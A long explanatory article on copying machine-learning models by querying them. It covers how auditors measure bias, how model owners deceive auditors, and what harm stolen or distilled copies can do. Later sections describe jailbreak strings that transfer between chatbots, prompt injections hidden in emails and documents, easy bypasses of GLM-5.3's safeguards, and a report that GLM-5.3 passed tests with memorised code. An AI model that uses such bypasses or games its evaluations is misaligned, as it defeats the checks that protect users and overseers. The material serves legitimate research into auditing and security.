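The copy's scores closely resembled the target's after a few hundred queries, but its disparity between groups matched the target's only after roughly 500 to 750. Before that, the copy often showed correctly which group the classifier served worse, but its estimate of the gap was far off. An auditor who checked only whether the scores agreed would have trusted the copy too early.

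Even 750 queries is very few by the standards of commercial copying, since DeepSeek would have sent that many in about 75 seconds at the average rate Anthropic reported for July. But the figure comes from one classifier with a large, planted bias and a copy built on a closely related model, so it may not hold for other targets. In the same study, the commercial model GPT-4.1-mini had a disparity between men and women of only 0.02 to 0.045 when asked to infer people's occupations from short biographies. A copy would have to be much more precise to measure a difference that small. Hartmann and colleagues based their estimates on the target's own answers rather than a copy's, because making a copy reliable would use up much of an auditor's query budget.

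## Can a model be audited for bias without copying it?

An auditor who only wants to measure the demographic parity gap often doesn't need a copy of the model. They can query the model about people picked at random from each group and subtract one group's approval rate from the other's. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) compares this method with learning a copy first and measuring the gap on the copy. Learning a copy can take far fewer queries, and it can also protect the auditor against an owner who changes the model after the audit.

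### Random sampling against learning the model

Random sampling estimates the gap to within $\varepsilon$ in about $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries, so halving the error takes four times as many. The number of queries is the same for a formula with three weights as for a network with billions.

An auditor can learn a simple model with far fewer queries. Suppose a lender approves everyone above a certain income. The auditor asks about an applicant in the middle of the income range, and the answer rules out half of the possible thresholds. Seven queries, each halving the remaining range, locate the threshold to within a hundredth of the original range. Most random applicants would add little information, because earlier answers already determine the model's decisions about them. Learning a linear model with $d$ features, like the lending formula, can take about $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries. The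 auditor then runs the copy on the whole population without querying the original again.

| Error allowed ($\varepsilon$) | Sampling | Learning, 10 features | Learning, 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 23 | 230 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 30 | 300 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 46 | 461 |

With 10 features and an allowed error of 0.01, learning needs 46 queries and sampling needs 10,000. With 100 features and an allowed error of 0.1, sampling needs fewer queries than learning.

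These figures leave out constants, which can be large. An auditor has to sample about 19,000 people from each group to measure the gap to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence when approval rates are near a half. The constants for learning depend on the population and the method, so the ratio of 200 to 1 is only a rough guide.

The copy must also match the original very closely. Its errors may all fall on the smaller group, so an auditor who wants an error below 0.01 with a 10 per cent minority needs 99.9 per cent fidelity. This is practical for a linear model, because going from 99 to 99.9 per cent takes only 50 per cent more queries. Nobody knows how to copy a large neural network that closely with a reasonable number of queries.

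Both methods assume that the auditor knows what kind of people the model judges. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, tested what happens when the auditor does not. They trained a model on Californian data to predict who earns more than $50,000, and its true gap between the sexes was 0.01. When they measured the gap using people from each of the other states, the result was wrong by about 0.13 on average, and no number of extra queries would have corrected it. An auditor with a good copy could at least run it again on the right population if they obtained the data later.

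They suggest that the owner run the model on its own records and release the results, after adding noise or replacing the real people with synthetic ones. The auditor then has the right population and doesn't need to query the model. But the auditor has to trust the owner to release the model's real decisions.

### What an owner can change after the audit

Even a perfectly accurate audit describes only the model that answered the queries, and the owner may replace it the next day. An auditor can repeat the old queries to check, so the new model has to give the same answers to those, but it can treat everyone else differently. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate $\hat\mu$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of the gap $\mu(h)$ for every model $h$ that the owner could switch to without contradicting an earlier answer:

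$$\max_{h\text{ consistent with the answers}}|\mu(h)-\hat\mu|\le\varepsilon.$$

Random sampling can fail this test badly. In their example, one group has $2n$ members, with $n=1/\varepsilon^2$, and the model refuses everyone in the other group. The auditor queries $n$ members of the first group at random, which is 10,000 people out of 20,000 when $\varepsilon=0.01$. Suppose the model approves 40 per cent of them. The auditor correctly reports a gap of about 40 points. The owner can then lower the gap to 20 points by refusing all 10,000 people the auditor did not ask about, or raise it to 70 by approving them all, and repeating the audit's queries would not reveal either change.

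The strongest argument for extracting a nearly complete copy is that it leaves the owner no significantly different model to switch to, because the auditor's queries have ruled out every model except a few that agree about almost everyone. Yan and Zhang point out that the auditor can stop a little earlier, once all the remaining models have nearly the same gap, even if they still disagree about individuals. They describe the best possible way to choose queries for this, but it takes too much computation, so they also offer a practical version that needs somewhat more queries.

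The argument depends on the auditor knowing what type of model the owner uses, and on that type being fairly simple. In the example, the owner's model can produce any combination of decisions about the 20,000 people, so the auditor would have to ask about all of them to learn it. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that when a type of model can fit any data, no way of choosing queries protects better against switching than random sampling. They also point out that Yan and Zhang tested their method only on linear models and small data sets. Near-complete extraction therefore protects the auditor best when the model is simple and easy to copy, and gives little protection with the large models that many companies use.

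Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much room for switching an audit of a given size leaves. Let $N$ be the number of decisions the owner could reverse to widen the gap, $B$ the number of queries and $s_{\max}$ the size of the larger group. Then the owner can always widen the gap by at least

$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}}.$$

The bank approves 540 of 900 majority applicants and 40 of 100 minority applicants, a gap of 20 points. It could widen the gap by approving the 360 majority applicants it refused and refusing the 40 minority applicants it approved, so $N=400$. An auditor with 200 queries can fix at most 200 of those decisions. The bank could still change the other 200, widening the gap by 200/900, or 22 points, to 42 points. This assumes that the auditor chose the 200 most useful people to ask about. A random 200 would include only about 80 of the 400, and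 the gap could then reach 84 points.

This is a worst case, since few banks would want the most discriminatory model that could pass the audit. When Verma and colleagues restricted the owner to ordinary linear models and neural networks, the gap widened less than the formula allows. Larger audits reduced how far the owner could widen the gap but did not prevent it.

### Deceiving the auditor during the audit

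An owner can also cheat while the audit is going on. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, gave that name to the practice of making an unfair model look fair, and showed how an owner could do it with a copy. The owner trains a simple, readable copy of its own model and presents it as the explanation of the model's decisions. Their program, LaundryML, searches through short lists of if-then rules for one that makes

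$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement with the model}+\beta\cdot\text{gap}+\lambda\cdot\text{number of rules}$$

as small as possible. A higher $\beta$ gives a fairer and less faithful copy.

For a model that predicts people's incomes, the program found a copy with 90.8 per cent fidelity and a gap of 0.058, compared with the model's real gap of 0.13. For a model that predicts reoffending, it found a copy with a gap of 0.080 instead of 0.17, but with only 74.8 per cent fidelity. An auditor who can query the real model would soon notice that the second copy is wrong about one person in four. The income copy would be harder to dismiss, because a copy made in good faith might have a similar fidelity.

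Explaining one decision at a time makes the deception even easier. Aïvodji and colleagues took 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected and who came from parts of the data where it favoured men. For each woman, they found a list of rules that also rejected her but showed no gap between men and women among people similar to her. She would therefore receive an explanation that matched her result and looked fair.

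A model's owner can also deceive auditors by giving them a separate API with a fairer model behind it. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, proved that an auditor who sees only that API cannot detect the substitution. Extraction would not help, because the auditor would get a faithful copy of the fairer model instead of the one ordinary users get. The auditor needs a second source that the owner cannot manipulate, such as the outputs those users see.

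The two sources do not have to match perfectly. In the experiment, the auditor inferred people's gender from their names, which was right 94.2 per cent of the time. Checking 127 people would therefore produce about seven mismatches even with an honest owner, so the auditor would suspect deception only if there were clearly more. With 127 checks among 750 queries, the auditor caught a deceptive owner 70 per cent of the time. The auditor must measure the accuracy of this inference independently, because an owner who supplied the figure could understate it and pass off false answers as ordinary mismatches.

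Owners have already treated investigators differently from other users. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters investigation into Meta's public ad library. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to search for scams. It then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads it found, which made the problem look smaller to the regulators than it was.

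### Hiding which queries count

If the model's owner knows which queries belong to an audit, it can hide bias with very few false answers. Suppose an auditor asks about 200 people in each of two groups. Each changed answer moves one group's approval rate by half a percentage point. Godinot and colleagues calculate that two changed answers out of 400 are therefore enough to hide a disparity that exceeds the permitted limit by one percentage point. If one group has only 40 members in the audit, changing one answer in that group is enough.

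The example is a little unfair to auditors, because a sample of 400 has a margin of error of about 10 points and could not have measured a one-point disparity. But hiding a larger disparity also takes few false answers, such as 20 for a disparity of 10 points.

An auditor can plant canaries, which are queries whose true answers they already know, perhaps from asking through an ordinary customer account. If the owner changes the answer to a canary, the auditor has caught it. With $k$ canaries among $n$ queries and $m$ false answers, the chance of this is

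$$1-\left(1-\frac{qm}{n}\right)^k,$$

where $q$ is the probability that the owner fails to recognise a canary. Two false answers in 400 are hard to catch this way. With $q=0.8$, five canaries succeed only 2 per cent of the time and 50 canaries 18 per cent.

Their remedy is to make the owner answer many more queries without telling it which ones count. The owner and the auditor agree on a large set of people, and the owner records the model's decision about each in a table. The owner then gives the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the table, so it cannot change the entries later. The auditor looks up a random selection of entries using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method of reading a table entry without revealing which one. For each lookup, the auditor encrypts a list that has a 1 at the position they want and 0 everywhere else. The owner multiplies the table by this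 list without being able to decrypt it, which produces an encrypted answer that only the auditor can read. Each query takes about 0.12 seconds with a table of one gibibyte.

The owner now has to falsify answers throughout the larger set. Godinot and colleagues calculated how this affects an owner who wants to hide half of its disparity from an auditor with 50 canaries.

| Data and groups compared | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, hidden audit | Chance of being caught, ordinary | Chance of being caught, hidden |
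|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card defaults, gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 2% | 3% |

The number of false answers quadruples, but the owner also answers twice as many queries, so the share of false answers only doubles. Even that is probably too optimistic, because the calculation uses a very cautious formula for sampling error and so assumes that an owner who wants an 80 per cent chance of passing would remove the whole disparity. For race in the COMPAS data, the formula's safety margin is 11 points, whereas the typical sampling error is about 2. An owner could probably reach the same chance of passing with about 95 false answers instead of 156. The canaries would then catch the owner about 75 per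 cent of the time, which is only slightly better than 68 per cent.

The method also protects only the people in the agreed set. An owner could make fair decisions about them and keep discriminating against everyone else.

### Asking only for comparisons

Whereas hidden queries limit what the owner learns about the audit, bias probes keep the auditor from learning too much about the model. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026), the auditor can submit people only in pairs, with one person from each group. The owner returns the difference between the two decisions: 1 if the model approves only the first person, −1 if it approves only the second, and 0 if it treats both alike. The average over many pairs equals the demographic parity gap.

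The bank's approval rates are 60 and 40 per cent, so with random pairing the answer is 1 for 36 per cent of pairs (0.6 × 0.6) and −1 for 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4). The difference is 20 percentage points, which equals the gap between the two approval rates.

A bias probe is a rule that predicts these comparisons. The auditor learns the rule by querying only the pairs on which the remaining possible rules disagree. Because the probe covers the whole population, it can show where the disparity is concentrated, which a single number cannot. On the COMPAS data, for example, it showed larger disparities for non-white defendants with several previous arrests. Ajarra and Basu warn that such patterns do not show what caused the model's decisions.

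After 1,000 queries, the probes were generally more accurate than random sampling or reconstruction (learning the model itself). With a linear model on COMPAS, the probes' error was 0.00002, compared with 0.00005 for Yan and Zhang's method, though both errors are too small to matter in practice. Reconstruction sometimes had no error because the experiment gave it a finite list of candidate models that included the target. A real auditor would not have such a list.

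To measure how much information an audit leaked, Ajarra and Basu counted how many candidate models remained possible afterward. If the answers reduce 1,000 candidates to 20, the audit has leaked $\log_2(1000/20)$, or about 5.6 bits. Probes leaked substantially less than reconstruction at every query count tested.

But a comparison reveals both decisions when its answer is 1 or −1, as it is for 52 per cent of pairs in the bank example. An auditor who has found one approved minority applicant could then pair that person with each majority applicant in turn and learn every decision. Ajarra and Basu prevent this by requiring the method of forming pairs to be fixed before the audit starts, so the protection depends on the owner enforcing that rule. They also prove that finding a small set of comparisons that identifies the model is NP-complete, meaning that no known method does it efficiently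 in every case. This does not rule out training an approximate copy on the comparisons, and most copiers want only an approximate copy.

Ajarra and Basu simulated an owner who falsified answers when the auditor's running estimate showed a disparity. With a linear model on COMPAS and a 40 per cent chance of falsifying each answer, the probes' error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021, while reconstruction's error rose from 0 to 0.074 and the owner hid the bias in one of the five runs. Reconstruction is vulnerable because it discards every candidate model that contradicts an answer, so one false answer can eliminate the true model.

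To withstand this, the auditor asks about many similar pairs and takes the most common answer. This works only if false answers and real differences in the decisions for similar pairs together affect fewer than half of the responses. It can also take many queries. By the paper's formula, an auditor who needs 100 reliable comparisons from an owner who lies 40 per cent of the time has to repeat each one about 400 times, even if similar pairs always get identical decisions. An owner who lies consistently, for instance by putting a fairer model behind the audit API, would defeat the method.

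The evidence is also limited to small data sets. COMPAS has records on a few thousand people, and the other two real data sets, on German borrowers and on students, are smaller. Ordinary APIs return individual decisions, so the model's owner would have to build a special interface for comparisons.

### Explanations that give the model away

An owner who limits auditors to comparisons may be revealing much more to its customers. A refused applicant may receive a counterfactual explanation, which describes a similar person whom the model would have approved, such as "You would have got the loan if you earned £3,000 more." This helps the applicant, but it also helps anyone who wants to copy the model, because it reveals the model's decision for a second person, usually close to the point where the decision switches from refusal to approval.

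Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, trained copies on both the decisions and the explanations. They tested this on three neural networks that predicted income, reoffending and credit card default. With 250 queries, the copies had a fidelity of about 90 per cent or more. With 1,000 queries, they reached about 94 per cent for income, 93 per cent for reoffending and 98 per cent for credit. Knowing the target's architecture made little difference, but not knowing the population reduced fidelity on the income model to about 85 per cent.

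They report that ordinary extraction did worse even with many more queries, for example reaching 81 per cent fidelity on the income model after 8,059 queries. That comparison is weak because the ordinary copies of the income and credit models had accuracies of 76.06 and 77.86 per cent, almost exactly what one would get by always giving the more common answer. This suggests that their training failed, so the advantage of explanations is probably smaller than it looks. The result for 250 queries does not depend on that comparison.

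Auditors can use the same explanations as copiers, so an owner that withholds them to prevent copying also makes its decisions harder to challenge. Query limits offer little protection, because a few hundred requests look like normal business and a copier can spread them over several accounts. It therefore makes little sense for a bank that explains its refusals to block an auditor's queries to protect its model.

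### Proofs, commitments and direct inspection

Cryptography addresses model switching more directly. The owner publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. The code reveals nothing about the weights, but the owner cannot later find a different model that matches it. The owner then gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the model, that the committed model passes the fairness test on the audit data. Customers can later demand proof that the same model decided their case.

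This removes much of the reason for extracting a copy. In Yan and Zhang's example, an owner bound by a commitment could not change its decisions about the 10,000 people the auditor had not asked about, so the random sample would be enough, however complicated the model.

However, proving that a model is fair on the audit data does not prove that it is fair to everyone else. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that an owner who sees the audit data beforehand can choose training data that produce a model made to pass. One such model was over 99 per cent accurate in the audit but less than 30 per cent accurate on new data of the same kind. The cryptography worked correctly throughout, and the same method worked on fairness tests. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable, mostly because the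 schemes used or allowed public test data. The remedy is for the auditor to draw data the owner has not seen, after the owner has committed to the model.

Proofs also take a lot of computation to produce, especially if they have to cover how the owner trained the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, calls this substantially harder than proving a single answer, because training is long, often random and far more complex. One system, Confidential-PROFITT, can prove that a model's owner trained it under fairness constraints, but it works on decision trees. All these schemes still need an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers audits shared among several auditors, one of whom may secretly work for the owner.

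The technically simplest alternative is to give the auditor the model itself, as Rotterdam did. Godinot and colleagues concluded from their result on flexible models that regulators should get more than black-box access. The auditor still has to check that the file is the model customers face, either through a commitment or by comparing its decisions with those customers received. The owner has to trust the auditor not to leak the file. Special hardware that runs the model without letting anyone read it could reduce that risk, but then both sides have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

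Commitments, hidden queries, comparison interfaces and inspection all require the owner to cooperate. A regulator may be able to compel that, but a journalist or an academic usually cannot. They have only the ordinary API and any second source they can find. They can estimate the size of the gap by sampling, but they still need a copy to find out why it exists or to test more invented applicants than they can afford to query.

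## What harm can be done with a stolen copy?

An auditor can test many invented applicants on a copy of a lender's model, but a fraudster can do the same to learn which false claims would get a loan. Someone with a copy can also search it for information about the people whose data was used to train the original, or use it without the owner's restrictions. Even someone who means no harm can cause it by using a copy with the original's faults in a new setting.

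### Practising attacks on a copy

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a model misclassifies it, for example by rewording spam until a filter lets it through. An attacker without a copy of the filter must test every attempt on the real one, and its owner may notice hundreds of near-identical messages. A stolen copy lets the attacker work out the best change in private and send the real filter only the finished message.

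Whether that message gets through depends on the copy's fidelity on altered messages. Suppose the copy lets through 100 altered messages. The real filter also has only two possible answers, so if it agrees with the copy on 70 of them, those 70 get through. Fidelity can be much lower on altered messages than on ordinary ones. The copies that Jagielski and colleagues made of their clothing classifier agreed with it on about 93 per cent of ordinary test pictures, but on only 65 to 74 per cent of adversarial ones.

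An attacker can make up for a rough copy by changing the input more. Take a filter that adds up weighted features of a message and blocks anything above a threshold. The smallest change that gets a message through, of size $d$, follows the direction of the filter's weights. The attacker can follow only the copy's weights. If the two directions differ by an angle $\theta$, the attacker needs a change of size

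$$\frac{d}{\cos\theta}.$$

At 20 degrees the change has to be 6 per cent larger than the minimum, and at 60 degrees it has to be twice the minimum. Larger changes are easier for a person or a second filter to detect.

Oliynyk and colleagues note that evasion attacks began with email, and a well-known case of evasion through a copy also involved email. In 2019, the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers found that Proofpoint's commercial email filter wrote its scores into message headers. They trained a copy of the filter on these scores and used it to find words that improved a message's score. Messages containing those words also scored better with the real filter. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2019-20634.

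Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, copied three commercial translation services by training on their translations. The copies came within 0.6 points of the originals on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. The researchers then used the copies to find inputs that caused errors, and many of those inputs also caused errors in the originals. In one English sentence, changing 100°F to 102°F made Google's German translation give the temperature as 22°C.

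With chatbots, attackers mostly want to get past refusals. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used open-weight models to find strings of text that made the models answer requests they would normally refuse. One was Vicuna, whose developers had trained it on users' conversations with ChatGPT. The strings worked more than 80 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 but only about 2 per cent of the time on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggested that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers might explain the difference. Claude 2 may also have had better defences.

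Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested that explanation in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* and found that attacks carried over more often between models that represented harmless prompts in similar ways internally. When they trained one model on another's harmless answers, attacks that worked on the trained model carried over to the other more often. Someone copying a model can therefore build a good target for practising attacks without asking the original for anything forbidden.

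Attacks do not carry over to every model, however. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried 31 published attacks on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, and reported that none succeeded (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The attacks hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to make an AI assistant work for the attacker. CAISI also used a program that repeatedly refined its attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones. An attack developed on a different model may need to be refined in this way on the target or a very similar model.

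Copying a chatbot is also a roundabout way to attack it. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) describes bypassing the original's safeguards directly as the standard method today. Practising on a copy makes most sense against spam filters and fraud detectors, where every failed attempt on the original may alert the owner.

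### Looking for private training data

A model can reveal information about the people whose records were used to train it. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists six ways to obtain such information, from membership inference to recovering the training data itself. Membership inference uses differences in a model's output to tell whether a record was in its training data.

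Suppose an HIV clinic trains a model to predict which of its patients will need hospital care. The model makes a prediction with 99 per cent confidence for a patient in its training data, because it has partly memorised that patient's record, and with 85 per cent confidence for a similar person who was not in the data. An attacker who knows the patient's details and notices the unusually high confidence can infer that the patient attended the clinic, and so has HIV.

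Copying tends to blur this difference. If a copier uses the model's answers about other people to train a copy, neither record is in the copy's training data, and it might give both 88 per cent confidence. The copier could preserve the difference by querying the clinic's model about the patient, but would then see the 99 per cent directly and not need a copy.

Distillation alone gives only limited protection to the teacher model's training data, as Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*. Membership inference on the student model, which tests whether a particular record was in the teacher's training data, could succeed even when nobody had queried the teacher about that record. This is because a memorised record also affects the teacher's answers to other inputs, and the student learns from those answers. The attacks worked best when the student's training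 data resembled the teacher's, or when the attacker had slipped examples into the teacher's training data. A clinic's model is therefore at greater risk from another clinic with similar patients than from a stranger who sends random queries.

A stolen file of weights contains everything the original model memorised. The thief can search it for memorised data without query limits or logging. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an open-weight language model, to reproduce people's names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training data.

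The campaigns against Claude may put the copiers' own customers at more risk than Anthropic's. Anthropic says the sessions that Xiaomi replayed through Claude to make training data contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of Xiaomi's users. The requests that DeepSeek passed on included working login details for a Russian government database. If these companies train on this data without cleaning it, their models may memorise some of it, and anyone can search a model whose weights are public. Anthropic presented no evidence that this has happened.

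### Abilities without safeguards

Training a leading model to refuse some requests is the only one of its safeguards that changes its weights. The filters and account checks are separate programs on the developer's servers, so someone who copies the model by training on its answers doesn't get them. The copy could still learn to refuse if its training data included enough refusals, but a company collecting answers about coding will see few refusals, and someone who wants an unrestricted model will delete them.

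In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that models built by unauthorised distillation were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and in September it wrote that the safeguards "do not transfer". In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said instead that such models "have, in practice, been released without proportionally robust safeguards". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had already been more cautious in February, warning that malicious actors could copy abilities "without necessarily replicating" the safety measures. The October wording is the easiest of Anthropic's three to defend because it describes what companies have released, not what distillation does to a model. But critics could object that a developer decides for itself what to release.

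Anthropic also says its own research found that a model distilled from a leading one can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either. It argues that this happens because general reasoning helps with nearly every task. It published no figures when it made this claim in September.

Kaunismaa and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, published figures suggesting that the subject of the copied answers matters a good deal. In dangerous chemistry, training on harmless answers from a closely related field closed about 40 per cent of the gap between an open-weight model and an unrestricted leading one, while answers about science or engineering in general helped much less. The experiment supports the claim that copying adds dangerous ability, but it cannot show whether copying weakens safeguards, because it started from open-weight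 models whose refusals other people had already removed.

Some evidence suggests that safeguards on the original model limit misuse. In May 2026, Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States using Claude in work on bird flu that could have produced a more dangerous virus. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used two of its weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and planning. With a copy of a stronger model that lacked the filters, the researcher would not have faced this obstacle.

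### Zhipu and GLM-5.3

The accusation most relevant to malicious use concerns Zhipu's work on hacking. Anthropic says that before releasing its model GLM-5.3, Zhipu turned public lists of software vulnerabilities into capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Zhipu then allegedly collected solutions from the top model of another American laboratory, which Anthropic does not name, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them.

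Zhipu had tried Anthropic's Fable first, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees switched to the other two models because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. If so, an owner's safeguards can limit what someone copying the model learns, even though the copy does not inherit them.

noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August under the title "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities". "Emergent" implies that the hacking skill was a by-product of training for programming, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of a campaign aimed at that skill. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. It then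 published them under a licence that lets anyone use and modify the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for hacking.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 against Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit (a working attack on a software flaw) for known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. In a set of 100 harder tasks on other software, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4 per cent and Mythos Preview at 6 per cent. Both differences could easily be chance. GLM-5.2, released two months before GLM-5.3, completed none of the harder tasks.

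Some of this ability may come from memory. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes tests in which GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the security company Irregular had planted in open-source code. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code it remembered from training. That would help much less with unfamiliar software. But when an Anthropic researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day, it found several unknown bugs, which it could not have remembered, and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

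*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, so the tests by CAISI and Irregular are a useful check.

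| Tester | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 30 openly malicious requests about hacking | Refused most |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 10 exploit-building tasks with no stated malicious purpose | Refused none |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Sensitive questions about biology | Answered more often than American models, less often than other Chinese ones |
| Fasano and colleagues, September | GLM-5.3 | Simple ways round the safeguards | Succeeded 64–100% of the time |
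| Irregular, reported by Pogorelec, October | GLM-5.3 | 13 simulated attacks with several stages | Refused none, completed three |

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are more favourable to Zhipu than Anthropic's for GLM-5.3. CAISI found that published methods of getting round GLM-5.2's refusals did not work well and often made its answers less detailed. Zhipu may have weakened the safeguards between versions, or Anthropic may have used better techniques. The kind of request also matters, because a model that refuses to help a self-declared criminal may still build an exploit for someone who gives no reason. Security professionals legitimately make such requests every day.

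### Distillation, or the developer's choices?

None of these tests shows that distillation weakened the safeguards. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse both DeepSeek and Zhipu of distilling American models, yet Zhipu's GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, including one from DeepSeek. Distillation alone could explain this difference only if the companies distilled different amounts or different material. A simpler explanation is that Zhipu put more effort into training its model to refuse.

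Publishing the weights matters more than either. CAISI points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompts. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. Kaunismaa and colleagues could simply download versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma that other people had already altered never to refuse. Nobody suggests that Meta or Google made these models by secretly distilling Claude. For an attacker willing to use an altered model, the model's capability matters, and the original developer's refusal training makes little difference.

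Distillation could still increase the harm by giving attackers a capable open-weight model sooner. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Irregular says GLM-5.3's results follow a progression that closed models began with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before Zhipu announced GLM-5.3.

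Organisations with access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before models like GLM-5.3 arrived. If distillation saved Zhipu three months, defenders had three months less to find and fix such flaws. Defenders can also use GLM-5.3, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge, but an attacker needs only one flaw that hasn't been fixed.

The most capable open-weight models come from companies accused of distillation, and may owe some of their ability to it. This complicates the argument that stolen abilities add little because attackers can already download open-weight models. A fair comparison would be with the best open-weight model that would exist if nobody had distilled Claude or GPT, and nobody knows how good that would be. It is also unclear how much distillation contributed to GLM-5.3's hacking ability. Its improvement over GLM-5.2 on the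 harder tasks suggests that training aimed at hacking made much of the difference, but that training could have used distilled solutions, Zhipu's own practice problems, or both.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. A researcher would train two versions of one base model, one on a leading model's answers and the other on equally good answers from elsewhere, such as paid experts. Both versions would then get the same safety training. If the distilled version refused fewer dangerous requests, distillation would be the cause. If the two refused equally often, and both became safer with more safety training, the weakness would come from the developer's choices. To measure how distillation affects ability, the researcher would train a third version on the leading model's answers, leaving out those about hacking, and see how much worse it was at hacking than the distilled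 version.

Zhipu could run this experiment on GLM-5.3, but outsiders would have to use smaller models. Outsiders could also compare the downloadable GLM-5.3 with the version Zhipu runs for its customers. CAISI ran its tests of GLM-5.2 on CAISI servers, so the results leave out any filters on Zhipu's service. If the service refuses many more requests than the downloaded model, Zhipu knows how to build safeguards but lost them by publishing the weights.

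Anthropic's new defences may provide another test of distillation's effects. The company says early evidence suggests the defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If that holds and other American companies do the same, the next Chinese models will have learned much less from American ones. A wider gap in ability would then suggest that distillation had been important. If the Chinese models' safeguards stayed just as weak, that would suggest that the developers, rather than distillation, were responsible. The comparison would be imperfect because the Chinese companies will also change other things and have already stored many answers from American models.

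### What people did with leaked weights

Leaks show what can happen when people obtain a model without distilling it. In October 2022, someone broke into the systems of NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, and its image model appeared online. Hobbyists ran it on home computers and blended its weights with those of other models, so many later anime image generators contained parts of it. NovelAI had built the model on Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download, so the leak mainly gave people better anime pictures without a subscription.

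Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in March 2023, worried officials more. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley warned Meta that people could use it for spam, fraud, malware and harassment. Most of the known uses were more ordinary. About a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran LLaMA on a laptop, and hobbyists trained the model into chatbots, some of them sexually explicit. The leak ended Meta's control over who could have the model, but it didn't remove any refusals, because Meta had not trained LLaMA to refuse requests. In July, Meta published the stronger Llama 2 for almost anyone to use, which makes it hard to say what harm the leak caused.

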